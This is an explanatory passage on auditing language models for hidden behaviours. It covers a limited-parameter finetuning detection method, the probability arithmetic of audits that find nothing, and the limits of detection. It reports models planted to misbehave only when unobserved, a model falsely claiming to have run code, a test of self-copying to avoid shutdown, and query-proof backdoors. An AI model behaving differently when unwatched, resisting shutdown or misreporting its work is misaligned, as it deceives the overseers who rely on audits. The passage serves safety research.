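Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to expose a hidden behaviour without finding the situation that activates it. They train the suspect on open examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small share of its adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should extend it to others more easily than a model that has to learn it from nothing. Their measure is

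R = (score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them),

where the score says how strongly the model shows the behaviour.

Researchers trained five models to behave badly only when told that nobody would review their answers, and a well-behaved counterpart for each. Ten questioning techniques failed to distinguish the flawed models from their counterparts. When training could change only 5% of the weights, every flawed model learned its bad behaviour more readily than its counterpart learned the same behaviour.

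An auditor usually has no such counterpart, so Kane and colleagues also compared different behaviours within a single model. Four of the five flawed models learned their own hidden behaviour far more readily than the other four behaviours. The exception was the model whose flaw was leaving tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the five learned well. The method also worked on an unplanted flaw in Qwen3.6-35B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. At 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in the model.

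The other behaviours take the place of a clean model here. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must suspect the behaviour, or a related one, and write examples. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The share of weights also matters, because models learn nothing if it is too small and the difference disappears if it is too large.

### What a failed search shows

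How to interpret an audit that finds nothing depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand, how often the audit finds real flaws and how often it wrongly flags sound models. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20% of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and the audit finds the flaw in half of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound models.

If an audit of 1,000 models correctly flags 100 of the 200 flawed ones and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 sound ones, 820 models pass, of which 100 are flawed. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a model is flawed from 20% to about 12%. Being flagged raises it to about 56%, since 100 of the 180 flagged models are flawed.

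In general, if π is the share of models with a flaw, d the detection rate and f the rate of false accusations,

P(flaw, given that the audit found nothing) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

With the same π and f, a detection rate of 90% would lower the probability to about 3%, but a rate of 20% would lower it only to 18%.

Repeating the audit may not help much. If a detection rate of 50% means that every flaw has an even chance of being found each time, a second, independent audit would find about 50 of the remaining 100. If it means that the audit always finds half of the flaws and never finds the others, all 100 would pass again. AuditBench suggests something in between. With plain conversation, its agent found the concern for animal welfare in nearly every run, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs.

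A model can also pass because the test never gave it a real opportunity to misbehave. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits in which models had a chance to weaken controls over themselves. One scenario tested whether a model would copy itself elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. Several models got the best possible score because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Such a score is weak evidence about what a model would do if it noticed.

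The hardest input to estimate is the detection probability d for flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop gradually in training, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's internal representations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise found that the changes from fine-tuning were concentrated in a few directions in the weights. For the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, d is practically zero for any auditor who can only query the model, so a failed search would leave the probability of such a backdoor almost unchanged.
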